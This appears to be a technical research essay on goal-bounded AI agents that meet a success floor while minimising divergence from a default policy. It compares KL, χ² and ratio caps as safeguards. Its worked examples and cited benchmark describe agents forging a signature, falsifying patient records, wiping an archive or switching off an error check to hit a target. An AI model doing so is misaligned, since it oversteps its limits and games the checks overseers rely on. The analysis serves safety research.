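# Divergence from a Default Policy as the Secondary Cost of a Goal-Bounded Agent

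## What does it mean to secure success first and stay near a default second?

A goal-bounded agent is an AI system that must reach a goal with at least a stated probability and gains nothing by exceeding it. If its user asks for a 90 percent chance of getting a document signed in time, it has no reason to work towards 99 percent. Most reinforcement learning theory instead assumes an agent that tries to maximise a numerical reward. A target of "at least 90 percent" is easier to meet than a maximum, so it leaves many behaviours open, and the agent needs a second criterion to choose among them. One proposal is to choose the behaviour that departs least from a default, such as what an existing model would have done, what people do in the same position, or doing nothing.

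Staying near the default is appealing because people have usually seen what it leads to, but haven't seen what a novel plan would lead to. How much safety this provides depends on which default the designer picks and how the designer measures distance from it.

### The formal problem

Researchers usually describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state and, for each action, the probability that it leads to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Given an MDP and a policy, one can calculate the probability that a run reaches the goal.

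*Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes* (Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving a loan application. An impatient client applies at once and, if the bank does not accept the form directly, gives up with probability 0.7 instead of reworking it. This client fails to get a loan with probability 0.411. The task is to find the policy closest to the client's present one that lowers this probability to 0.2 or less. The solution changes only one decision. At the rework stage, the client resubmits with probability 0.86 instead of 0.3.

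The goal-bounded agent faces the same problem. Write π for its policy, π₀ for the policy from which departures count, and D for the measure of departure:

minimise D(π, π₀) subject to P(success under π) ≥ p

The number p is the success floor. D is called the secondary cost because it matters only among policies that meet the floor. The policy π₀ is the reference policy, also called the default or base policy, and its chance of reaching the goal is the base success rate, b. If b is at least p, the agent can copy the reference policy with zero divergence. If b is below p, the agent has to depart from the reference policy, and it chooses the departure with the smallest D.

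Much of the literature uses KL divergence for D. This is the average of log(agent's probability / reference probability) over the agent's actions, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The fraction is called the policy ratio. If the agent always takes an action that the reference takes half the time, the policy ratio is 2 and the divergence is log 2, about 0.69 nats. Other proposals measure how far the agent's actions are from a no-op, the action that counts as doing nothing, or use an imitation anchor, which penalizes departures from a policy learned from demonstrations, usually human ones.

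Even in a small problem, the best plan can depend on how divergence from the default is measured. Kobialka and colleagues measure the number of states in which the client's decision changes, the average change and the largest change. The plan above changes one decision by 0.56. If only the largest change mattered, the best plan would instead change no decision by more than about 0.51 and compensate by also changing what the client does after an error or a consultation.

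A poorly chosen cost can leave the problem without a solution. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (Savas, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that must reach a target with the highest achievable probability and, among the policies that do so, minimize a cost that counts for less the later it falls. In one example, the agent can stay where it is at no cost or move to the target at a cost of 1. If it moves with some fixed probability δ > 0 at each step, it eventually arrives with probability one, and its expected cost with a discount factor of 0.9 is δ / (1 − 0.9(1 − δ)). This is 0.91 for δ = 0.5 and 0.01 for δ = 0.001. Lowering δ always lowers the expected cost, but an agent that never moves fails to reach the target, so no policy is best. A deadline prevents this problem by limiting how long the agent can delay.

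If the agent's probability estimates are wrong, a policy that meets the floor in its model may miss it in practice. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) addresses a related but stricter problem. Its method takes a past run that fell short and looks for the fewest action changes that would raise expected reward to a threshold, even under the least favourable probabilities within the estimated bounds. This worst-case requirement leaves a margin for estimation errors within those bounds.

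### What the floor leaves open

Suppose an agent must obtain a supplier's signed form by Friday. It can wait, which fails. It can send three reminders, which succeeds, or forge the signature in one file edit, which counts as success because a signed form is in the folder on Friday. The base model would choose these options with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, so the base success rate is 0.10. The floor on the success rate is 0.9.

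A policy here is three probabilities that sum to one, and it is acceptable whenever the probability of waiting is at most 0.1. Always sending reminders is therefore acceptable, but so are always forging and every mixture of the two. If all possible policies are drawn as points in a triangle, the acceptable ones fill 19 percent of its area, and their probability of forgery ranges from zero to one. The floor did not create this ambiguity, because an instruction to maximise success would rule out waiting altogether but still leave open whether to remind or to forge.

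Setting a floor instead of maximising widens the set of acceptable policies, considerably so in larger tasks. Maximising usually singles out one policy or a few nearly equivalent ones. With a floor, a small change to an acceptable policy in any direction usually leaves it acceptable. Designers can use that freedom to ask for safer behaviour. Until they do, the agent's behaviour is undefined beyond meeting its target. It could send the reminders and also do much else, such as handing the job to a second agent that does maximise, and still meet that target.

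Agents built on language models sometimes take the equivalent of the forger's route. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) contains 40 scenarios that put an agent under pressure to hit a performance target. In one, a script admits patients whose laboratory result is 10.0 or lower, and an agent decides to "correct" the patients' records, citing data quality. Each scenario has two versions, one that orders the agent to reach the outcome and one that only states the ideal figure, to separate obedience from initiative. Models that broke a rule often judged the same conduct unethical when asked about it later. Anthropic's 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview likewise described a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete tasks. These findings are evidence that how an agent succeeds needs attention, but none of these agents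 had a success floor with a secondary cost, so the findings don't yet show that staying near a default would help.

### Three ways to combine success and nearness

Putting success first is one of three common arrangements, and the other two are more familiar from the training of language models.

| Form | What the agent solves | What the designer sets | What can give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor first, cost second | minimise D subject to P(success) ≥ p | the level of success | nearness, without limit |
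| Weighted sum | maximise P(success) − βD | the exchange rate β | either one |
| Divergence budget | maximise P(success) subject to D ≤ δ | the permitted departure δ | success |

The weighted sum is the standard objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chat models on people's preferences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives it as reward minus β times the KL divergence from the model at the start of training. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it began. *Don't Forget Your Teacher* (2019) instead uses the budget form, in which a student policy maximizes its performance while keeping its KL divergence from a teacher's policy at or below δ.

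Only the weighted sum lets the agent trade success for nearness to the default at every level. The agent raises its chance of success until any further gain would add more divergence than the gain is worth at the rate β, even if that means stopping at 0.40. With a floor, the agent makes this trade only above p. If p is 0.90, it will accept a 0.90 chance of success when 0.99 is available, but not 0.89. With a budget, the agent has no reason to trade, because staying below the divergence limit brings no benefit. It raises its chance of success as far as the limit permits, which may be higher than anyone asked for or lower than they need.

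In well-behaved cases the three forms can pick the same policy. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) minimises KL divergence from a reference policy subject to a minimum expected reward, and shows that the solution has the same form as the RLHF optimum. If reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, expected reward is the probability of success, so this is the goal-bounded agent's problem with KL divergence as the cost. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) shows, in a language-model setting, that for any divergence budget tight enough to bind, some penalty weight leads to the same unique optimum.

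But the penalty weight that matches a given success floor differs from task to task. When each plan either works or does not, a KL penalty with a fixed weight multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. Raising the success rate from 0.10 to 0.90, as in the earlier example, takes a factor of 81. With the same weight, an agent whose base success rate is 0.001 reaches only about 0.075. A designer who wants 0.9 on both tasks would need two different weights, but could use the same floor for both.

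Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make this point about deep learning in general in *Position*. They argue that a weight sets the rate at which one objective is traded for another, when the designer wanted one of them to reach a particular level. In one of their examples, finding the weight that would make half of a network's parameters zero took seven full training runs. They also describe a problem for which no weight works, which is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some limit between 0 and 1. The right answer is where sin x equals the limit. But every weighted sum has its minimum at one end of the range, so the solver either exceeds the limit or reduces sin x to zero, which leaves cos x at its maximum. Their guarantee that a suitable weight exists requires a convex problem, and Kobialka and colleagues prove that their version of the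 nearest-policy problem is in general not convex. So for agents that act over many steps, we cannot assume that a weighted sum will lead to the same choice as a floor.

Ramirez and colleagues confine their advice to non-negotiable requirements, and accept penalties for softer preferences. The floor-first form of the goal-bounded agent treats success as the hard requirement and nearness to the default as the preference. If nearness is there for safety, one might want the reverse. When only a bizarre plan can reach a floor of 0.9, a floor-first agent carries it out, however far that plan diverges from the default. A divergence budget would have stopped it. It seems sensible to set both a floor and a maximum divergence, and to have the agent report back when it cannot satisfy both.

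### The proposal in aspiration-based agents

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) explicitly suggests that a goal-bounded agent should stay near a default. The agent it describes has no reward function. Instead, the user names some measurable quantities and a set of acceptable expected totals for them, called an aspiration, such as buying ten oranges or apples in all at no more than one euro apiece. At each step the algorithm chooses one candidate action freely and mixes in others that offset it, so that the expected totals stay inside the acceptable set. If the agent's model of the world is right, it is certain to fulfil the aspiration. Further criteria can guide the free choice of candidates.

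A success floor, which requires success with probability at least p, is a special case. The quantity is 1 if the run ends in a desired state and 0 otherwise, so its expected total is the probability of success, and the aspiration is the interval from p to 1. The user can also cap the probability of bad outcomes. In the signed-form task, the user could cap the probability of forgery at 0.01, but only if someone had thought of forgery beforehand.

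"Deviation from default policy" is one of the general safety criteria that Dima and colleagues propose to cover harms nobody listed. They suggest that the default might come from observing humans or other agents at similar tasks, and they measure the deviation by KL divergence, summed over the remaining steps. The agent has not yet settled its own probabilities when it compares candidate actions, so it uses a rough estimate, such as equal probability for each candidate.

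They want such criteria because they worry about optimisation itself. An agent that maximises a slightly wrong objective may score well in a way nobody intended, often through extreme or nonsensical actions, and the criteria are meant to steer it towards more conservative ones. For the same reason, they advise against strictly minimising any safety criterion, including this one. They define the deviation criterion and give formulas for computing it, but they do not test whether it makes an agent's behaviour safer.

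## What does an agent do when the cost is KL divergence from a base policy?

With KL divergence as its secondary cost, a goal-bounded agent becomes more likely to do what the base policy does when it succeeds. If the outcome of every plan is certain, the agent's policy can be computed with one multiplication per plan. If outcomes are partly random, the agent has to plan backwards from the goal, and it then favors the most reliable ways of succeeding, whether or not they are good.

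### When every plan has a certain result

Suppose each plan either always reaches the goal or never does. If the base success rate b is below the success floor p, the policy with the smallest KL divergence is:

successful plan: base probability × p/b

failing plan: base probability × (1 − p)/(1 − b)

Its divergence from the base policy is:

p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b))

In the signed-form task, where b is 0.10 and the floor is 0.9, the agent multiplies the probabilities of the two successful plans by 9 and divides the probability of waiting by 9. It sends reminders with probability 0.81 instead of 0.09, forges with probability 0.09 instead of 0.01, and waits with probability 0.10 instead of 0.90. The KL divergence from the base policy is 1.76 nats.

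No acceptable policy diverges less from the base policy than the one given by the multiplication rule. For a policy with success probability q, the divergence is the sum of three parts. The first is the expression above with q in place of p. The second is q times the divergence between how the policy and the base policy divide their successes among plans. The third is the corresponding term for failures, with weight 1 − q. The second and third parts are never negative, and they are zero only if the policy keeps the base policy's proportions within each group. The first part grows as q rises above b, so among acceptable policies it is smallest at q = p. The multiplication rule keeps those proportions and sets q = p, so it minimizes all three parts. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on training language models, relies on the same decomposition when it uses a two-outcome divergence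 as an easily computed lower bound on the full one.

The general theory comes from *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* (Csiszar, 1975), which treats KL divergence as a kind of squared distance. The member of a convex set of distributions nearest to a given distribution is called its I-projection. The policies that meet a success floor form a convex set, because a mixture of two acceptable policies is also acceptable, so there is only one nearest policy. Csiszar also showed that if the set fixes the average of some quantity, the nearest distribution is the original one multiplied by an exponential function of that quantity. Success is either 1 or 0, so the rule needs only two multipliers.

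*The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (Yu, 2022) extends the result to "at least" requirements and works out the case where success must be certain. The nearest policy is then the base policy conditioned on success, and its KL divergence from the base policy is −ln b. In the signed-form task, the agent would use reminders with probability 0.9 and forgery with probability 0.1, a divergence of 2.30 nats.

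The agent in this example forges nine times as often as the base policy, but forgery still accounts for one in ten of its successes, the same share as under the base policy. KL divergence does not depend on whether a plan is harmful, so the agent keeps the base policy's ratio of good to bad ways of succeeding.

The divergence cost strongly discourages forgery as the main method but slightly favors keeping it as an occasional one. An agent that sends reminders with probability 0.9 and otherwise waits has a divergence of 1.85 nats, about 0.09 more than the minimum. An agent that forges with probability 0.9 and otherwise waits has a divergence of 3.83 nats. A designer who knows about the forgery option can rule it out for very little extra divergence, but the secondary cost alone will not rule it out.

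*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes the same behaviour in language models trained on a pass-or-fail test. Many possible models would pass every time, and a small KL penalty selects the one the paper calls the filtered model. This is the base model conditioned on passing, so it keeps the base model's relative probabilities among the outputs that pass. According to *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail reward tends towards solutions close to the base model even without an explicit KL penalty.

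The proof assumes that the agent can set the probability of each plan separately. A neural network often cannot, because changing one output's probability also changes others. Dymetman argues that pressure for near-perfect success then pushes the model towards a handful of outputs. In his toy example, three of five possible outputs pass, and the base model gives those three probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. One candidate policy keeps these proportions and passes 93 percent of the time, with a divergence from the base model of 0.44 nats. Another passes 98 percent of the time but puts a probability of 0.88 on a single output, with a divergence of 1.22 nats. An agent limited to these two policies would choose the first if the floor were 0.90, but a floor of 0.95 would force it to choose the second and lose the base policy's proportions.

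### When chance affects the result

Now suppose the supplier responds to reminders only 80 percent of the time, while forgery still always works. The agent can change the probabilities of its own actions but not the probability that the supplier responds to a reminder, so it can no longer multiply the probability of every successful run by p/b.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to put a price on success. Let λ be the value of success in nats. The agent maximises λ times its probability of success, minus its total expected divergence, and then adjusts λ until its probability of success is exactly p. For a given λ, it works backwards from the end of the task:

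V(s) = λ if the task has ended in success, 0 if it has ended in failure

Q(s, a) = the expected value of V in the next state, after action a in state s

π(a|s) is proportional to π₀(a|s) × exp(Q(s, a))

V(s) = ln Σ π₀(a|s) × exp(Q(s, a)), summing over the actions a

V(s) is the best the agent can still achieve from state s, counting both the value of success and the penalty for future divergence. In each state, the agent maximizes its average Q minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. *Bellman Policy Optimization* notes that this one-state problem has a unique solution, which the third line gives. The fourth line gives the value of that solution. Dima and colleagues derive a similar pair of formulas, without a reference policy, for a different safety criterion that measures how unpredictable an agent could make its surroundings.

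At λ = 0 the agent copies the reference policy, and raising λ raises its chance of success. *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) proves that a suitable multiplier exists for a class of continuous-time systems if the probability of failure changes continuously with the multiplier. This condition always holds in a finite task, because each line of the recursion changes smoothly with λ. The problem is also convex when written in terms of how often the agent takes each action in each state. The non-convexity that Kobialka and colleagues found for other measures of distance therefore does not arise here, and a floor on the probability of success leads to the same policy as a suitably weighted KL penalty. If the floor p equals the highest achievable probability of success, λ may have to grow without limit, and if p is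 higher, no value of λ is enough.

With the unreliable supplier, the agent makes a single decision. Q is 0 for waiting, 0.8λ for reminders and λ for forgery. A floor of 0.9 requires λ to be about 11, and the agent then sends reminders with probability 0.50, forges with probability 0.50 and almost never waits. Forgery now accounts for more than half of its successes, up from a tenth when reminders always worked.

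The 0.9 floor partly explains the forgery. Reminders alone succeed 80 percent of the time, so any policy that reaches 0.9 has to forge at least half the time. With a floor of 0.75, the agent could succeed often enough without forging by sending reminders 94 percent of the time. The KL-minimal policy still forges 21 percent of the time, because this lowers the KL divergence by 0.27 nats.

The agent keeps the base policy's odds between good and bad methods only if the methods are equally reliable. Otherwise the factor exp(Q) shifts the odds toward the more reliable one, and a larger λ shifts them further. This is a weakness of the proposal, because a dishonest shortcut doesn't depend on anyone else's cooperation and so is often reliable.

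### Copying successful runs does not copy their luck

A simpler method avoids the recursion. One runs the reference policy many times, keeps the successful runs, and trains the agent to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls this success conditioning and notes that it has many names. Developers of language models do it when they sample many answers, discard the wrong ones and fine-tune on the rest. When each action has only one possible result, success conditioning gives exactly the KL-minimal policy for a floor of 1.

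This equivalence fails when outcomes depend partly on chance. A run may succeed because of good actions, good luck or both, and as Russo stresses, a policy that imitates the run can repeat only the actions. With the unreliable supplier, 88 percent of the base policy's successes come from reminders and 12 percent from forgery. An agent that copies these proportions succeeds only 82 percent of the time, because a fifth of its reminders go unanswered.

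Russo illustrates the problem with a two-armed bandit, a one-step choice between two options. One arm succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505. The reference policy picks each arm half the time, so it succeeds with probability 0.5. The better arm accounts for 50.5 percent of those successes. Picking it that often raises the probability of success to 0.50005, which is 1 percent of the improvement possible from always picking it. Success is very weak evidence of which arm was picked, so conditioning on success hardly changes the policy.

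A goal-bounded agent that solves the problem properly moves much further:

| Policy | Probability of choosing the better arm | Probability of success | KL divergence from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.50000 | 0 |
| Success conditioning | 0.505 | 0.50005 | 0.00005 |
| Floor of 0.502 | 0.700 | 0.50200 | 0.082 |
| Floor of 0.505 | 1.000 | 0.50500 | 0.693 |

No policy can meet a floor above 0.505. Below that level, small gains in success require large changes in behaviour. If each arm's result were certain, the two-outcome formula would give a divergence of 0.000008 nats for going from 0.5 to 0.502. The actual divergence is about ten thousand times higher because the agent can influence the outcome only slightly. The formula is still a valid lower bound when chance is involved, but it can be far too low to serve as an estimate.

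Russo proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the probability of success. He also proves that in each state, the relative advantage of the new choice of action equals the size of the change in policy, measured by χ² divergence (the variance of the policy ratio under the reference policy). In the bandit, both quantities are 0.0001. A developer can therefore tell that the new policy has barely improved just by comparing it with the reference policy, without running it.

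Success conditioning has no parameter for setting the floor. With a floor of 0.9, it overshoots in the original signed-form task, where it reaches certainty, and undershoots when the supplier is unreliable. Repeating the procedure raises the success probability, but slowly. In the bandit, each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better arm by 1.02, so the agent needs 43 rounds to reach a success probability of 0.502.

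### What the total over an episode rewards

The divergence between whole runs is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the situations the agent reaches. The probabilities of chance events cancel in the policy ratio because they are the same under both policies. The deviation criterion of Dima and colleagues is a sum of this kind.

A step adds no KL divergence if the agent acts as the reference policy would in the same situation. This holds however the agent got there, even if the reference policy would never have reached that situation itself. The agent therefore has a reason to diverge once, early on, to reach a situation where the reference policy succeeds unaided.

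Suppose an agent has to enter 20 invoices without a mistake. The base policy enters each one correctly with probability 0.8. It can also load a template at the start that prevents all mistakes, but does so only 5 percent of the time. Always choosing the right entry without the template adds 0.22 nats of KL divergence per invoice, or about 4.5 nats in all. Always loading the template adds 3.0 nats, once. The KL-minimal agent mixes the two methods and uses the template in 82 percent of its successful runs. With 10 invoices, careful entry adds only about 2.3 nats in all and the template's share falls to 33 percent, so the agent is more likely to make a single large departure from the base policy when the task is longer.

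Loading a template is harmless, but the same calculation applies if the agent's first action is to switch off the check that rejects wrong entries. If the reference policy would do that once in a thousand runs, always doing it adds 6.9 nats of divergence. Always taking an action that the reference policy takes half the time adds 13.9 nats over 20 steps. The agent could disable the check and then behave quite normally, with half the divergence of a long series of mild departures. Total divergence can therefore be low even when one action changes everything after it.

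The use of KL divergence as a control cost comes from engineering. In *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, Todorov (2009) considered a system that changes randomly on its own, according to what he called its passive dynamics. A controller can change the probabilities of the system's next states. Its cost at each step is the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the passive ones, plus a cost for being in an undesirable state. In his simplest example, a fair coin has a cost of 1 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The controller could make the coin always land tails, but the best policy lowers the probability of heads only to 0.27, because biasing the coin further would increase the KL divergence by more than it reduced the expected cost of heads. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) restated Todorov's class of problems as a search for the distribution over whole trajectories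 with the smallest KL divergence, an approach they call KL control.

Todorov's main result was that this cost makes planning much easier. Planning normally requires solving the Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow it. Solving it involves a search over actions. Todorov made the equation linear by replacing the value with its exponential, which he called desirability. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, his method approximated shortest path lengths about five times as fast as dynamic programming computed them.

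For a goal-bounded agent whose actions have certain results, the desirability of a state is exp(V), and the linear equation has a simple solution:

exp(V(s)) = 1 + (exp(λ) − 1) × the probability that the reference policy succeeds from s

The agent therefore needs to know only how often the reference policy would succeed from each state, which a developer can estimate by running it. The agent steers towards states from which ordinary behaviour tends to succeed. Todorov noticed the same tendency in a shortest-path problem. Where several routes were equally good, the controller could leave the choice to the passive dynamics at no cost, but where only one was good, forcing the right move incurred a cost of 0.6. He describes this as a preference for error tolerance, which would be welcome in many tasks.

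The linear equation doesn't carry over to tasks with chance, because Todorov lets the controller choose the probabilities of the next states directly, except that it cannot make a transition possible if the passive dynamics rule it out. Applied to the unreliable supplier, his equation would have the agent plan as if it could make the supplier more likely to reply, which it can't. The tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) similarly treats control as exact probabilistic inference when the dynamics are deterministic, and uses an approximate, variational form of inference when they are not. In the recursion above, the agent takes the expected V over chance events before taking the exponential, so it cannot plan on changing their probabilities.

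### Which way round to measure the divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the cost could be KL(π₀‖π) instead of the KL(π‖π₀) used so far. KL(π‖π₀) averages log(π/π₀) over what the agent does, while KL(π₀‖π) averages log(π₀/π) over what the base policy does. Both versions select the same policy when results are certain, the floor is below 1, and the agent can set every probability freely. The three-part argument proves this for either version. The two versions differ in which other policies they rule out.

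KL(π‖π₀) is infinite if the agent ever takes an action that the reference policy never takes, but small if the agent only drops an action that the reference policy takes occasionally. Giving up forgery resulted in a divergence of 0.09 nats. KL(π₀‖π) is infinite if the agent drops any of the reference policy's actions, so the agent can't give up forgery entirely. It penalizes completely new actions only modestly. An agent that takes such an action half the time, and otherwise copies the reference policy, has a divergence of only 0.69 nats.

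KL(π‖π₀) is the better choice for an agent that should stay near a default policy for safety. The direction matters most when the default never succeeds. Every policy that meets the floor then has infinite KL(π‖π₀), so a sensible agent would report that it cannot do the task. If the agent used KL(π₀‖π) instead, with a floor of 0.9, it could spend 90 percent of its runs on a plan that the default never follows, at a divergence of 2.30 nats.

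Both versions are used in machine learning. Russo explains that Trust Region Policy Optimization, a training algorithm, limits KL(π₀‖π) at each update, which forces the new policy to keep trying the old policy's actions. This helps with exploration, which isn't the purpose of a safety default. Russo also shows that χ² divergence, which success conditioning implicitly limits, lets the agent drop actions but restricts rare actions more tightly than KL(π‖π₀) does.

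The order in KL(π₀‖π), with the trained policy second, is also used when training a model to match a target. Dymetman points out that one cannot train a language model π by minimising KL(π‖filtered model), because the filtered model never fails and the divergence is therefore infinite for any model that sometimes does. Minimising KL(filtered model‖π) works, and amounts to imitating successful outputs. The usual labels for the two orders are unreliable, so it is safer to check the order in each formula. Russo calls KL(π‖π₀) "forward", while Dymetman calls the same order, with the trained policy first, "reverse".

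The infinite cost of unprecedented actions gives less protection than it may seem to when the reference policy is a standard language model. Dymetman notes that such models give every possible output some probability, however small. Every output therefore has a finite cost, which grows only with the logarithm of its rarity.

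## How much protection does a small divergence give against rare disasters?

A small KL divergence does not guarantee that rare disasters stay rare. In the signed-form task, the KL-minimal policy multiplies the probability of any event by at most nine, but another policy with the same KL divergence could multiply the probability of a rare event by 2,500. To rule this out, a designer has to limit the policy ratio. Even that helps only if the reference policy almost never causes the disaster.

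### What 1.76 nats allows

Suppose the base policy wipes the company's contract archive in one of every 10,000 runs while dealing with the form. The success floor is still 0.9, and the result of every plan is certain. If the runs that wipe the archive also produce a signed form, the KL-minimal agent multiplies their probability by 9, to 0.0009. If they don't, it divides their probability by 9, to about 0.00001.

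Under the KL-minimal policy, a 0.0009 chance of losing the archive on each task becomes a chance of about 59 percent of losing it at least once over 1,000 such tasks, compared with about 10 percent under the base policy.

These figures require knowing the agent's exact policy. Suppose an auditor knows only that the agent's KL divergence from the base policy is 1.76 nats. Merging outcomes never increases KL divergence, so the auditor can treat each run as having just two outcomes, archive wiped or archive intact. If q is the agent's probability of wiping the archive, then:

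q ln(q/0.0001) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.9999) ≤ 1.76

At q = 0.25 the first term is 1.96 and the second is −0.22, so they sum to 1.74. The limit on q is therefore just above 0.25. An agent could wipe the archive in a quarter of its runs, behave like the base policy in the rest, and diverge no more than the KL-minimal agent does.

That agent would miss the success floor, because only the KL-minimal policy meets the floor at a divergence of 1.76 nats. But training rarely finds the exact minimum, and at 1.86 nats an agent can meet the floor and still wipe the archive in 3.6 percent of its runs, if those runs count as successes. Under the base policy, one success in 1,000 involves wiping the archive. Raising that share to 4 percent of successes adds only 0.1 nats to the divergence.

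Keeping the probability of the disaster below 1 percent would require a KL limit of 0.036 nats. Under that limit, the agent could raise its success rate only from 0.10 to about 0.19.

### Why rare events cost so little

Let δ now stand for the base probability of a rare action, and suppose the other actions are equally likely. Russo proves that as δ approaches 0, the largest probability the agent can give the rare action shrinks like 1/log(1/δ) under a fixed KL budget and like √δ, which is much faster, under a fixed χ² budget.

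The proof compares the KL and χ² divergences that result from giving the rare action probability q when the default policy gives it a small probability δ. The KL divergence is roughly q ln(1/δ), so making the action a hundred times rarer under the default policy adds only about 4.6q. The χ² divergence is at least (q − δ)²/δ, which increases about a hundredfold.

In the signed-form task, the χ² divergence of the KL-minimal policy is the agent's average policy ratio minus one:

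0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (1/9) − 1 = 7.11

For an event of base probability δ, the two-outcome version of χ² divergence is (q − δ)²/(δ(1 − δ)). An auditor who knows that the total is 7.11 can therefore conclude:

q ≤ 0.0001 + √(7.11 × 0.0001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.027

This is about a tenth of what the KL figure allows, but still 270 times the base probability.

The table also includes total variation distance, which is the amount of probability the agent moves from some outcomes to others, and, in the last row, the largest policy ratio over all plans. Each row takes the KL-minimal policy's value on one measure and gives the highest probability that any policy with that value could assign to a rare event.

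| Measure | Value for the KL-minimal policy | Highest probability if the base probability is 0.0001 | Highest probability if the base probability is 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| KL divergence | 1.76 nats | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| χ² divergence | 7.11 | 0.027 | 0.0027 |
| Largest policy ratio | 9 | 0.0009 | 0.000009 |

Total variation gives almost no protection, because it depends only on how much probability the agent moves. The agent has to move 0.8 from waiting to something that succeeds, and the distance is the same whether it moves that to reminders, forgery or wiping the archive. With total variation as its secondary cost, the agent would therefore have no reason to prefer reminders to forgery. If the supplier answers only 80 percent of reminders, the agent would prefer forgery, raising the probability of forgery from 0.01 to 0.83 and leaving reminders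 at 0.09.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove a similar result for agents that maximise reward within a total variation limit. Any action that such an agent takes more often than the reference policy does must be reward-optimal. If the reward is flawed, those actions may be the ones the designer fears. The theorem holds even when the reference is the trusted policy itself, and they find further problems when it is a learned imitation. They prefer KL divergence because it rules out anything the reference policy never does, but little follows from this about outcomes that are merely rare.

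### What χ² divergence can guarantee

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use χ² divergence to show when pursuing an imperfect goal still improves what the designer cares about. They assume that the measured reward and the true reward have a positive correlation r under the base policy. Measuring both improvements in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove:

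true improvement ≥ (1/r) × (measured improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The KL-minimal policy in the signed-form task does well by this test. Its success rate rises by 0.8, or 2.67 standard deviations. The square root of 7.11 is also 2.67, so the right-hand side is positive for any positive r. If signed forms are correlated with good outcomes under the base policy, the agent improves outcomes on average. But the archive may still be unsafe, because the average can improve while a rare disaster becomes nine times as common.

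A related problem is that a learned reward model may be accurate on the reference policy's behaviour but not on the agent's. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) shows that a bound on the model's error for the reference policy's behaviour also holds for the agent's if it is multiplied by a factor that grows linearly with the χ² divergence.

The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues applies to occupancy measures, which describe how often an agent visits each state and what it does there. In their simulation of insulin dosing, penalizing divergence in occupancy rather than in actions mattered more than the choice between KL and χ². The measured reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. An agent with no penalty scored −599 on patient health (in thousands), against −73 for the base policy. A KL penalty on actions only brought the agent back to −73, while penalties on occupancy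 brought it to −49 using KL and −48 using χ². A policy with slightly lower doses stayed close to the base policy in its actions but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The action penalty was an average per step, so small departures could add up to a very different result.

### Capping the policy ratio

A cap on the policy ratio directly limits how much more likely the agent can make any event. If the agent is never more than nine times as likely as the reference to choose any plan, it can't make any event more than nine times as likely as it would be under the reference.

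The best-known method of this kind is the quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that a quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and then samples at random from the best fraction q of a base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer samples from the top tenth. A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the base distribution to choose any given action, so its expected harm is also at most 1/q times as high. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful. Taylor also shows that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility.

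A quantilizer can be identical to the KL-minimal agent when the goal is pass-or-fail and each plan's outcome is certain. In the signed-form task this happens at q = 1/9, where the quantilizer samples from the top ninth of the base distribution. That ninth contains all the successful plans and a small probability of waiting.

The ratio cap is the only limit in the table that bounds expected harm however large the disaster is. Suppose an event of base probability δ does harm of 1/δ, so its expected harm under the base policy is always 1. With δ = 0.0001, a policy could raise the expected harm to about 2,500 within the KL limit, 270 within the χ² limit and 9 within the ratio cap. With δ = 0.000001, the figures are about 160,000, 2,700 and 9. The KL results are consistent with *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), which concludes that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors in the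 reward, meaning that very large errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore.

The cap gives the least protection on tasks where the reference policy rarely succeeds, because meeting the success floor then requires a looser cap. When results are certain, a policy with a cap of c can succeed with probability at most c × b, where b is the base success rate, so a success floor of p requires a cap of at least p/b. For a floor of 0.9 and a base success rate of 0.10, the cap must be at least 9. If the base success rate were 0.001, the cap would have to be at least 900, and an event of base probability 0.0001 could then reach a probability of 0.09.

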